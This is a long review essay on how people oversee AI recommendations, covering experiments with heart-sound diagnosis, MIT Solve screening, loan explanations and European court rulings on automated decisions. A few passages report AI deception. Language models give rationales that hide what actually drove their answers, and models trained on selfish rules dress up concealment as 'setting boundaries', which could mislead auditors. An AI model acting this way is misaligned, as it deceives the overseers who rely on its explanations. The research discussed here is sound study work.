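In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the procedure with a malfunctioning AI. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy in validation as 96%.

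The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that 90% were correct for the first ten recordings, 60% for the next ten, 50% for the ten after that and none for the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants, the judgement-first group, classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their classification. The AI-first group saw the AI's answer before hearing the recording.

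Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the judgement-first group scored 52% and the AI-first group 65%, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. With 24 people in each group, the estimate of this gap is imprecise. Based on the published standard deviations, the true difference could be anywhere from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least when the AI has failed completely.

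There were only two possible answers, so every correct answer in the last block was an override. The judgement-first group overrode the AI about half the time, which is the rate expected by chance, but they were not guessing. The accuracy of their first answers did not fall significantly over the four blocks, and they did worse only after seeing the AI's answer. Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) reported it when asked directly about changes in the system.

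Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judgement-first group, confidence in the first answer had dropped significantly by the third block, while trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. They call this explanation tentative. Another reason for caution is that participants rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only on every fifth, so a fall in trust would take longer to show up. Over the whole experiment, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.40 to 3.03.

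At first, it was reasonable for the physicians to doubt themselves. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of heart sounds and believes the AI is right about 96%. If her mistakes and the AI's are unrelated, the AI is right in about 89% of their disagreements, so she should switch to its answer. The number of disagreements should have alarmed her. She would expect to disagree with an AI that good on about three in ten recordings, but she would disagree on seven or eight in ten if the AI were always wrong.

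Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that the participants worked in a controlled setting, with no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The AI declined rapidly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault may be subtle or intermittent. They also cannot separate the effect of the wrong answers in the last block from that of the mismatched display. Experience made no difference to the results.

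Experience did matter in an earlier mammography experiment. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that evidence of harm like this comes from smaller or non-randomised studies.

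The radiologists gave one answer per mammogram, after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the gap between 80% and 20% combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, separates the two by comparing answers before and after the AI's feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, it fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

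### Better than the AI, or no worse than the doctor

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight. One requires the person and the AI together to do better than the AI alone. The other requires only that they do no worse than the person would alone. The table applies both standards to the heart sounds, the meal photographs and a trial of medical diagnosis described below.

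| Task | AI alone | Person with AI | Beat the AI alone? | At least as good as unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, first block | 90% | 81% | No | Yes |
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | 58% | Yes | No |
| Meal photographs, with forcing | 75% | 57% | No | Yes |
| Medical diagnosis, judging first | about 90% | 82% | No | Yes |

The second and third blocks of heart sounds had the same pattern as the last, so no block met both standards. Each standard is also easy to meet without overseeing the AI well. A doctor can beat an AI that is always wrong by overriding it once, and she can match her unaided performance by ignoring the AI.

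Which comparison matters depends on what a hospital is considering. A hospital that might let the AI work alone needs to know whether the doctor adds anything, while one that might introduce an AI where doctors now work without one needs to know whether it makes them worse. Comparing doctors with and without the AI requires knowing what they decide unaided, which a judgement-first procedure records in every case.

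### When the AI was right

Judging first clearly helped in an experiment reported in *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026). The 130 participants tried to solve two well-known puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. Those who worked alone scored 33%, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start scored 49%. A third group answered first and could then consult ChatGPT, and their scores rose from 38% to 67%.

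The researchers had prepared ChatGPT's replies in advance, and all of them were correct. Participants saw a reply only if they clicked on a prompt, and those who had answered first clicked about twice as often (1.33 prompts each, against 0.63). Judging first therefore seems to have reduced underreliance by making people more interested in good advice. They also had two attempts at each puzzle, which may have helped. The experiment did not test whether they would have caught a wrong reply, a limit Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge.

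The order made little difference when real doctors worked with a strong AI. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and doctors using only conventional resources scored 75%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance. However, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (p = 0.026).

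The doctors who judged first had to paste their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to keep the doctor and the AI from seeing each other's answers until both are recorded, or the doctor may mistake a repetition of her own answer for confirmation.

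### What two answers reveal

Even when judging first does not raise accuracy, it produces two answers per case, one from before the person sees the AI's answer and one from after. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) shows how much an ordinary log can leave out. In the study, 150 volunteers in Spain read witness statements and rated fictional defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In one case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements.

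Of the 74 people who judged this case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 gave the rating that the statements supported. After seeing it, only 32 did, so at least 17 people abandoned a correct answer. Their final accuracy (43%) was not significantly better than that of people who saw the AI's assessment first (34%). But only 10 of the 74 adopted the AI's rating, and the remaining 32 chose "medium". Someone who saw only a log of final decisions would count 64 overrides out of 74 and would probably conclude that the AI had hardly influenced anyone.

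*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of how people change their answers after seeing an AI's. The switch fraction is how often they drop their first answer for the AI's, and the weight of advice is how far they move towards it. If a reviewer puts the probability of guilt at 20%, the AI's estimate is 80% and she settles on 50%, the weight of advice is 0.5 because she has moved half the distance.

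Recording a reviewer's answer both before and after she sees the AI's also separates the AI's influence from her own mistakes. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation might have made the same error alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* therefore defines overreliance more narrowly, counting only cases where the person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong and the person changed her mind.

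*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) gives the counts for 800 assessments that clinicians made first unaided and later with an AI.

| | AI right (536) | AI wrong (264) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 94 | 5 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15 | 28 |

The clinicians gained 56 correct answers, or 7 percentage points. About 504 of the 800 final answers matched the AI's, and 151 of these had started out different, which we know only because the clinicians also answered before seeing the AI's answer. An auditor looking for harmful influence could begin with those 151 files instead of all 504. The counts imply that 94 of the changes corrected an error and at most 28 introduced one. In the rest, the clinician replaced one wrong answer with another.

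The auditor should not attribute every change to the AI. In 15 cases the clinician abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it, so people sometimes change their minds simply because they look again. The auditor also needs to know the true diagnosis to judge whether a change did harm.

A hospital could detect a failing AI sooner, without waiting for diagnoses, by counting how often it disagrees with doctors' first answers. In the heart-sound trial, the accuracy of those answers stayed about the same while the AI got worse, so disagreements must have become more common. Two-thirds of the judgement-first group did not report a decline even when asked, but software could have counted disagreements across the whole group. A sudden rise might also mean that the patients or doctors had changed, so someone would have to investigate. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals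 and developers are better placed than busy physicians to spot such faults. For individual disagreements, Agudo and colleagues suggest letting a third person make the final decision.

All these uses depend on honest first answers. A hurried reviewer could click anything and then copy the AI, and her record would falsely show that the AI constantly changed her mind. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, warns that clinicians may withhold doubts and provisional judgements if others might use the record to evaluate them. They have some cause to worry, since mock jurors consider the order of reading when a radiologist misses something.

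A clinician's answers before and after seeing the AI's show whether she changed her mind, but not why. She may have heard a murmur she had missed, or she may have deferred to the AI. A hospital could ask for a reason whenever the answer changes, but keeping the first answer would then be easier than changing it, just as agreeing with the score was easier for Kentucky's judges. In the laryngeal study, asking for reasons would have discouraged the 94 changes that corrected a mistake as well as the 28 or fewer in which clinicians adopted the AI's mistake.

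## Reviewers who were shown the AI's explanation

When a clinician and an AI disagree, knowing the AI's reasons might help the clinician decide whether to change her answer. Developers often attach an explanation to each recommendation, hoping that reviewers will catch more mistakes. A field experiment tested this at MIT Solve, which helps social entrepreneurs find funding and receives thousands of applications a year.

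For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 people connected with Solve, such as staff and judges, and 156 students and recent graduates. These screeners made 3,002 decisions on whether 48 real health proposals should advance to the next round. Each screener worked in two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's pass-or-fail verdict on each of five criteria, or with those verdicts and a written rationale for each. Each proposal had a two-and-a-half-minute timer.

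When screeners could not see GPT-4's verdict, they agreed with it 54% of the time. They agreed 73% of the time when they saw the verdict alone and 75% when they also saw the rationale. The 54% is not much better than the roughly 46% expected from random decisions at the same pass rates. That chance rate is below half because GPT-4 was much stricter than the screeners.

On average, the rationale seems to have added almost nothing, but its effect differed between two kinds of decision. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the applicants had built a prototype. The other two called for judgement, including whether a proposal was good enough to be worth an outside expert's time.

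| GPT-4's verdict | Passed with no AI | Passed with bare verdict | Passed with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on a judgement criterion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it led screeners to reject another 11 or 12 proposals in every hundred. Experts and non-experts responded to GPT-4's rejections in much the same way. A rationale tells a screener little when she can look up the answer herself, such as whether a prototype exists. But a fluent argument may convince her that a proposal doesn't deserve an expert's time, because she can't look that up.

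The AI also changed the reasons that screeners recorded. Anyone who rejected a proposal had to name the criterion it failed. Among the proposals that GPT-4 marked as failing a judgement criterion, screeners rejected about 11% on a judgement criterion when they had no AI, a third when they saw only its verdict and 43% when they saw its rationale. The share they rejected on factual grounds hardly changed.

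Solve normally asks two people to screen each proposal, and they confer only if they disagree. If every proposal in the last row were equally likely to be rejected, both screeners would reject a given proposal without discussion about 6% of the time with no AI, 19% with the verdict alone and 31% with the rationale. Reading the same rationale also makes the two screeners a weaker check on each other.

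### Whether the choices got better

Rejecting more proposals was not necessarily a mistake, because Solve wanted to screen out over half of them and unaided screeners let 68% through. The researchers had set GPT-4's pass mark to match Solve's goal. Lane and colleagues measured quality by the scores that Solve's judges separately gave the 48 proposals. The table shows how much higher the judges scored passed proposals than rejected ones, so a bigger number means better screening.

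| Judges' score for | No AI | Bare verdict | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both forms of AI help improved the screening. Lane and colleagues conclude that the verdict alone worked best, but no gap between the last two columns exceeds 0.07 points, and with only 48 proposals, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

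Later versions of the paper find that the rationale raised compliance without raising quality, but they differ on whether screeners who read rationales still did better than screeners with no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they did. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer revision, which finds that only verdicts without rationales improved decisions.

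That revision uses a panel of four experts as its benchmark, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone. Screeners who were shown rationales rejected more proposals that the panel would have advanced, but passed fewer that it would have rejected. Both effects would appear if the rationales just made screeners stricter. In a first round, the extra rejections are probably the worse mistake, because later judges can still turn down a weak proposal but will never see a good one that the screeners rejected.

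Lane and colleagues also suggest that screeners who engaged more deeply, as measured by mouse clicks, were readier to override factual rejections that came with a rationale. Their figures don't quite show this, because even when the AI gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more rejected slightly more proposals, although the link was weaker than without AI. Rejecting a proposal also took extra clicks, because the screener had to select the criterion it failed.

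### Four explanations of one loan decision

A written rationale is only one kind of model explanation. Suppose a bank's model puts an average applicant's chance of default at 10%, and the bank declines anyone above 20%. One applicant has heavy debts and a recent missed payment. The debts alone would raise her risk to 16% and the missed payment alone to 14%, but together they raise it to 30%, so the model recommends declining her application.

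| Kind of explanation | What the loan officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature weights | Debts added 11 points and the missed payment 9 |
| Examples | Of the 20 most similar past borrowers, six defaulted |
| Counterfactual | With average debts, the model would have recommended approval |
| Written rationale | "Heavy debts and a recent missed payment suggest that she is struggling to keep up" |

The feature weights come from SHAP, a widely used method that adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one contributes. Debts add 6 points if they come first (from 10% to 16%) and 16 if they come second (from 14% to 30%), so their weight is the average, 11. The same calculation gives the missed payment a weight of 9, and the two weights add up to the 20 points that separate this applicant from the average one.

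These weights are easy to misread. Suppose the officer discovers that the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. Subtracting its 9 points from 30% leaves 21%, so she might conclude the bank should still decline. But the model's estimate without the missed payment is 16%, well inside the limit. A counterfactual for the missed payment would have shown her this estimate directly.

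Understanding a recommendation means being able to say what it is based on, what would change it and how it could be wrong. Feature weights help explain what it is based on, and counterfactuals help explain what would change it. Examples of past borrowers may point to an error if those borrowers don't resemble the applicant. The officer can't tell from any of the four explanations that a payment record belongs to someone else, though all except the list of examples might prompt her to look at the record.

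Jakubik and colleagues tested another kind of explanation with loan applications, showing participants the predicted outcome of each option as well as the recommendation. European courts have begun to settle the separate question of what a lender must explain to the applicant.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Early experiments seemed to contradict one another. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Two years later, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, explanations that made the AI's answer easy to check led people to accept fewer wrong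 answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the difference by how the effort of checking compares with its benefit. A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a loan officer believes that a recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that accepting a wrong one would lose her an hour. Skipping the check would then lose her six minutes on average. She will not spend 15 minutes reworking the file to save six, but if an explanation points her to the two entries that matter, she can check them in two minutes and probably will.

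An explanation can also change the reviewer's estimate of the risk. If a confident paragraph convinces her that the chance of error is only 3%, she expects to lose less than two minutes on average by skipping the check, and even the quick check no longer seems worthwhile. The same explanation can both make checking easier and make it seem unnecessary. Which effect is stronger may depend on the task and on how well she knows the subject. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024), a review, cites evidence for both effects and also reports that the results depend on people's expertise.

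Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A line through a maze does this completely, because anyone who follows it to the exit can see that the answer is right. In most oversight work, an explanation can help a reviewer find a mistake in the evidence but cannot show that the conclusion is correct. The loan officer, for example, can verify that the debts are real and belong to the applicant, but nothing in the file can prove that the applicant's chance of default is 30%.

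### What the newer experiments add

Most early studies tested feature weights and similar displays. Language models can now write a fluent paragraph explaining any prediction, and *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such paragraphs work better. The 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. All saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

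The explanations did not measurably change accuracy. Participants followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extreme persuasion had a weaker effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. In an exploratory analysis, participants' reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, which would explain the accuracy result.

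The neutral explanation had the clearest effect, so removing persuasive language from a system's explanations would not solve the problem. The tasks also gave participants no way to verify the AI's prediction. An explanation that a student studies hard and rarely misses school only repeats the table beside it, and nobody can tell from the table whether that student passed. If Fok and Weld are right, explanations will not help people detect errors in a task like this. Marusich and colleagues note that an earlier meta-analysis reached a similar conclusion about feature weights, which often did not improve decisions more than the prediction alone did.

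SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes another experiment, by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues, in which people corrected 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version of the researchers' paper called this difference a "persuasion paradox". In August 2026 they revised their statistics and reported that error correction did not differ significantly across the four kinds of support they had tested (p = .055). They dropped the phrase and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective".

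The explanations may have done harm even though the result narrowly missed significance. The probability estimate may well have helped, because people could use it to decide which answers to doubt, while the explanations were equally fluent whether the answer was right or wrong. But the results are too uncertain to justify replacing explanations with probabilities everywhere, and a probability helps only if the system's confidence matches how often it is right.

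Medical researchers have found mixed effects too. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and laypeople assessed images of skin. Adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation may have done more harm than good in some situations.

### Explanations that do not describe the model

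An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. The SHAP weights in the loan example are faithful in a limited sense, because they come from the model's own calculations, though in compressed form. A written rationale is not guaranteed to be faithful, because a language model produces it like any other text, by predicting plausible words, and a plausible reason may not be one that influenced the verdict.

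Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how to detect an unfaithful rationale in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose A, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. The researchers could tell the pattern had influenced the answers because they had put it there, much as Herdağdelen and colleagues could trace the farm analysts' choices to coin flips.

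The rationales at MIT Solve were incomplete for a simpler reason. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning and then gave a probability that the proposal met each criterion, and the researchers counted any probability below 75% as a fail. The prompt did not mention that threshold, so GPT-4 could not have cited it in any rationale, even though the threshold decided the verdict for every borderline proposal. A screener might read a mostly favourable paragraph and never learn that the proposal had failed by a few percentage points.

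An unfaithful rationale can still be useful, because its claims are about the case as well as the model. If GPT-4 writes that a team has no prototype, the screener can check the application to see whether that ground for rejection is sound, even if something else led GPT-4 to reject the proposal. She can check a person's written reasons in the same way.

*Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about accountability. People who hold someone to account judge the explanation she offers, since they cannot observe her thoughts. The paper proposes treating an AI system's rationale the same way, as evidence of the system's priorities even if it composed the rationale after the fact. In the experiments, three models trained on selfish versions of everyday moral rules began to justify their choices by self-interest. But they also used the language of safety,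 describing concealment as "setting boundaries", so an auditor who read only a few rationales could have mistaken the models for responsible ones.

Checking the facts of a case also cannot reveal a hidden influence. Suppose the bank's model marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and gives one applicant's debts as the reason to decline her. The debts are real and heavy enough to justify declining, so the officer confirms the rationale and signs. The officer has verified a justification for this decision, but has not learned whether the bank approves people with the same debts who live elsewhere.

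To find out whether the postcode affects the recommendations, an auditor would have to change it in many applications, leave everything else alone and see whether the recommendations change. This tests the model directly and does not require a faithful rationale, but a reviewer with one file open cannot do it.

### Reasons for both options

When the AI gave screeners at MIT Solve a rationale for rejecting a proposal, it did not also give them reasons to pass it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that a system show the evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person, instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. He calls this evaluative AI. The loan officer might read that the applicant has held the same job for nine years and repaid two earlier loans, and also that she has heavy debts and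 missed a payment in March.

This addresses how the recommendation could be wrong, a part of understanding that ordinary explanations leave out. It also gives the officer no verdict to accept without reading the evidence. But because Miller's proposal withholds the recommendation, it will lose some correct decisions when a system is right more often than its users. At MIT Solve, the verdict alone improved the screening. A developer can still steer the officer through the choice of evidence, and a list with three points on each side makes a lopsided case look balanced.

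The results so far are discouraging. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) compared the approach with ordinary recommendations and found no significant improvement in people's decisions. Many participants made little use of the evidence they were given. Replacing a recommendation with evidence does not reduce the effort of thinking about the case, and may increase it.

A compromise would keep the verdict but add the best argument against it. According to Okoone, the MIT Solve researchers suggest testing rationales for both acceptance and rejection. The obvious place to start is with judgement criteria, since that is where a one-sided rationale affected decisions.

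### Explanations that people avoid

All of this assumes that reviewers read the explanations, but in a study by the economist Alex Chan, many chose not to. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes the study. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real, interest-free $10,000 loan. An AI had classified one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the classification, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of it when they could.

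Some reviewers seem to have avoided the explanation because of what they might learn from it. Participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid were more eager than others to see the prediction but more likely to skip the explanation, especially after Chan told them it might involve race and gender. In a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip it than participants with no stake in repayment. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so a general dislike of extra reading cannot explain the gap.

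Unlike Herbert, the personnel manager who had no way of knowing that he was discriminating, Chan's participants could have found out and chose not to. A bank that stores an explanation with every decision could cite these explanations as proof that its officers had the relevant information, even though more than half of the officers may never have opened them. Logging which explanations each officer opened would correct that impression.

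In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict over fairness and found that people also undervalue explanations for a more innocent reason. An AI had labelled a borrower high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the cause. Chan then told them, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate.

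That information should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the label, participants now knew that the AI had misread a harmless fact and could discount its warning. Otherwise, the warning still applied. Yet the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan walked them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%. Perhaps they felt that knowing about the certificate had already answered the question.

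A human reviewer is most useful when she knows something the system does not, but these participants did not see that they could use an explanation to find out whether their knowledge mattered. A bank could help by asking the officer something more specific than whether she wants an explanation. For example, it could ask her for any fact about the applicant that is missing from the file, then show her how much weight the model gave to the item that fact affects.

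Showing explanations automatically would at least prevent people from declining them. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus an explanation of how biased it was. The explanations made decisions fairer. But the bias figures came from a random number generator, so the experiment tested how people respond to such a warning, not whether a real system could measure its own bias accurately enough to give one.

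## Credit scores and dismissed drivers in European courts

A loan officer can skip the explanation of a recommendation, but the applicant she turns down may need it to challenge her decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation when software alone made the decision. Companies often reply that a person decided, so courts have had to work out when that is true.

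Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. Automatically refusing an online credit application is one example. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result.

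Article 15(1)(h) lets people find out whether a company is making automated decisions about them. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

### The score that decided a loan

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

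The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court was concerned that nobody would owe her an explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA said it had not decided anything. The court therefore asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

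The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that a credit score can itself be a decision about a person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. On those facts, SCHUFA's score was already a decision about OQ, even though the lender formally refused the loan. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the Advocate General, who advises the court, had argued that the lender's own step was purely formal in such a case.

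The ruling made SCHUFA's scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applied. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised the scoring. That court had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates how businesses use a score, not how an agency produces one. The ruling also let people like OQ demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which had the information.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, stresses that the result depends on the factual finding that lenders usually refused people with low scores. If lenders often approved them, the same score might fall outside Article 22.

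However, a high refusal rate is imperfect evidence of how much the scores influenced decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its officers would have refused 95 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed very little. If they would have refused only 50, the scores account for nearly half of the refusals. The bank could distinguish these cases with a judgement-first procedure, in which officers record their own decision before seeing the score.

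### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B) had rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, D&B sent her a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" in the calculation.

In 2019, an Austrian court ruled that this did not explain the score. The ruling became final, but D&B disclosed nothing more, and the Vienna city authorities refused to enforce it. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the new court thought D&B should give CK the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before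 and after hers, so that she could check the answer. The court asked the CJEU how much of this CK could demand.

In its 2025 judgment, the CJEU held that she has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and why it produced its result. D&B must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The CJEU suggests that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. D&B must also explain why the assessment that led to her being denied the contract differed from the one it sent her.

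The words "actually applied" matter because an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. "Equal weighting" was easy to understand, but it apparently did not describe the assessment the operator had received.

The CJEU's suggestion could leave CK in the same position as Herbert, the personnel manager. If D&B told her that an older person at her address would have passed, she would still not know why D&B thought younger people were less likely to pay a phone bill.

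CK also cannot tell whether D&B's explanation is true without seeing information that D&B may regard as secret. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU rejected this rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

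This is a sensible division of work, because an official can compare the formula with the explanation without giving the formula to D&B's competitors, and CK gets an account she can read. But it is slow. More than five years passed between the first court ruling in her favour and the CJEU's judgment.

### Two reviewers for every dismissal

OQ and CK had trouble finding out how their credit scores worked. Four Uber drivers had the further problem of proving that software had dismissed them, because Uber said its staff had made the decisions. They sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud.

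Uber told the courts that its software used dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud, such as a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. A specialist risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required the team to consider facts beyond the software's report, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement, according to *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a summary by the law firm De Clercq.

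In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The translation is by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' side.

Another law firm's account, BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, explains that Uber never told the court how its employees had influenced these three decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them respond. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that Uber also gave no examples or figures for drivers the team had spoken to between a temporary block and the decision on whether to make it permanent.

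Uber's own documents weakened its case further. Uber told users in its privacy statement that it used automated decision-making to close accounts for fraud, and its messages to the three drivers did not say what they had done.

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and its message described the conduct it objected to. The court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

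The court wanted evidence of what Uber's staff had done, but Uber's protocols described only what they should do. A log showing that two employees approved each closure would have proved little more than the signatures of Cigna's medical directors did. But the missing interviews do not prove that the team was careless, because someone could have studied a driver's trip records for an hour without calling him. The court found that Uber had failed to prove a real review. Resolving the doubt against Uber was fair, since it had access to its own team's records and the drivers did not.

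Uber therefore owed the three drivers an explanation. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) reports that it had to include the factors behind the decision and their relative weight in general terms. The court allowed Uber to withhold some details of its fraud detection, but not everything.

Six months later, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, from Britain and Portugal. Eurofound, an EU agency, reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* that the penalty was €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. The drivers' union ADCU says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber had sent the two drivers more information about its human review, which the appeal court had called symbolic, but nothing meaningful about the software.

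### Fines and rulings up to late 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. It was the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after a €1.2 billion fine against Meta, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

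The AP found that Uber's software had temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud and blocked or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The trade publication PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* dates the conduct to 2018–2022 and reports that Uber has since stopped it. Uber has appealed.

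The fine shows how expensive it can be to have no reviewer. In the 2023 case, Uber could at least describe a risk team. But the fine adds little about how good a review must be. The AP addressed that separately in draft guidance published in March 2025. Under the draft, reviewers need real authority to overrule the software and must use it when the case calls for it.

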